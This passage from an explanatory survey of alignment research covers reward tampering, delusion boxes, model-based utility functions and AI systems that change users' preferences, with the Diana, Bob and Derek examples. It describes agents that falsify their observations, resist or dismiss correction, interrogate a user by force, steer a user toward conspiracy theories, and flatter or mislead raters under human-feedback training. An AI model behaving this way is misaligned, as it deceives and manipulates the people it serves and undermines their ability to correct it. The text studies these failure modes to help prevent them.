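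Another repair is to make the user's intended reward function the target and treat everything she does as evidence about it, as in an assistance game. In the example, this agent immediately goes to the user to find out what she wants. However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how her behaviour relates to that reward. Designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. The agent might also seek evidence by unwelcome means, such as interrogating her by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two repairs, so that the agent learns about a fixed target but plans as though nobody will change its learning procedure. People can then replace the procedure without the agent resisting if the learning goes wrong.

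### Utility over a model of the world

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the general case as a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. They argued that several kinds of agent whose utility depends on observations would use it.

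*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent first learn a model of the environment from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of the environment according to that model. In one example, the agent has to predict a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it instead uses the delusion box to overwrite its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

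The result depends on the agent continuing to need information. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing if it stopped observing. Hibbard also gives two examples of such agents avoiding delusion, not a general proof that they do.

He does prove that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, because it would judge the rewrite by its present function, and acting on another function can't do better by that standard. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, a program that nothing outside the agent can read or change, and an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain. But an agent with a mistaken utility function has the same reason to keep it, as the rock collector did when it avoided the user.

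A drawback of Hibbard's method is that designers have to describe what matters before they know what the agent's model will look like. If utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent has to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. It may find nothing, or the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues add that the way a model stores beliefs can change. If one version stores 90% confidence that a task is complete as (0.9, 0.1) and the next stores it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

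Accurate observation doesn't protect people from influence either. Even if a drone has a perfect model of its owner, the easiest way for it to maximise his satisfaction with lunch may be to persuade him to like whatever is easiest to deliver.

### When the person changes

Some of the assistance games gave the person a new preference in each round, but the assistant had no effect on what it was. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. Their model is an MDP in which the person also has a changeable condition θ, covering whatever affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions affect both the next state and the next θ:

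P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

In one example, a program acts as Diana's personal trainer. At each step it can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the program to nudge her even at times when she will be tired.

| | Nudge | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
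| Reward according to energised Diana | 100 | −100 |

Suppose she starts out tired and the program runs for three steps. The totals depend on which Diana does the evaluating:

| Who evaluates each step | Always nudge | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is at that step | 100 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Diana as she was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana as she would have been without the program | −300 | 30 |

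In each row, no mixture of nudging and doing nothing beats the better of the two. The program therefore nudges her if it serves the Diana of the moment or the final Diana, and otherwise does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues consider four other objectives. A program that looks only one step ahead does nothing, because tired Diana prefers that. A program that must let her preferences develop as they would have without it also does nothing. A designer could declare one Diana to be the real one, but the program then simply follows the designer's choice. They themselves propose allowing only plans that every possible Diana likes at least as much as inaction, and picking a Pareto-optimal one among them. Tired Diana objects to every nudge, so this program does nothing either.

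Now suppose the program recommends videos, and instead of nudging Diana it can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them at first, but once he believes them, he wants to see more. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same mathematical structure as Diana's, so no general objective can get her off the couch without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would want the program to behave differently in the two cases, but nothing in the model's states, rewards or probabilities distinguishes them.

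Adding up the rewards of the moment also assumes that tired Diana's rewards and energised Diana's rewards are on the same scale. If we multiply all of tired Diana's rewards by 10, nudging is never worthwhile under that objective, however long the program runs. The rule that requires every Diana's agreement avoids this problem because it compares plans only on each Diana's own scale.

Shortening the program's horizon helps in some cases. With a horizon of two steps, the rewards of the moment add up to 0 for always nudging and 20 for doing nothing, so the program would leave both Diana and Bob alone. But a program that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust in its recommendations, which a longer horizon would include.

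Serving a person's original preferences doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A program that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate the life.

Carroll and colleagues argue that these choices are already built into existing methods. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly serve the user as they are at each moment. Standard training on human feedback comes closer to serving the final self, because people rate a language model's answers after reading them. It may therefore reward a model for flattering or misleading its raters. Training a system against a reward model learned at the start can serve the initial self.

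### Which self to serve

When a program can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide whether it should serve what the person wanted before the change or what they want after it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a user's future selves. Such a system may keep people from experiences that would change their values for the better. Updating the system's picture of the user quickly would partly prevent this, but it could make the system swing back and forth. It also wouldn't help Bob, because he would sincerely confirm his new tastes at every update.

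*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models can keep track of a user's changing preferences, and it counts only the current ones. This is reasonable because simulated life events cause the changes, but it would be much harder to defend if the assistant caused them.

Another approach is to ask which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's judgements about who should receive a kidney shifted over time in several ways. A system could give more weight to someone's newer judgements if she has reconsidered, but it should use a method that tolerates noise if her answers vary at random. To choose between these methods, the system must first determine why her answers changed.

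*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses working criteria for when an AI has distorted someone's values. They require explicit evidence that the AI caused the shift. Typical signs are that the user later feels "talked into" a moral position or resents having deferred to the AI. These criteria avoid blaming the AI for ordinary changes of mind, but they depend on the person later having regrets, so they would miss Bob if he stayed happy as a conspiracy theorist.

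Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing people anyway. They would let a system improve a person's estimated wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between layers of her preferences, such as momentary wants and lasting values:

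Σ γᵗ × (conflict at step t) ≤ ε

Here γ discounts later conflict and ε is the most conflict that the system may cause. This limit could justify nudging Diana if she has always valued being fit, even when she is tired. Another limit requires that the final self not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Energised Diana would pass this test, but so would Bob.

Kanwal and Tran's model can still distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because it represents beliefs separately from preferences. They want changes in values to rest on sound evidence, and Bob's new tastes rest on false beliefs, while Diana's need not. The model is only a sketch so far. They list several ways to measure the conflict between layers, such as comparing the actions each layer favours, but a system can't observe the layers and would have to infer them from her behaviour and words. In some cases there may also be no false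 belief to detect. Alice may understand the effects of fast food equally well when she asks her assistant to refuse it and when she orders it, and the assistant can't honour both requests.
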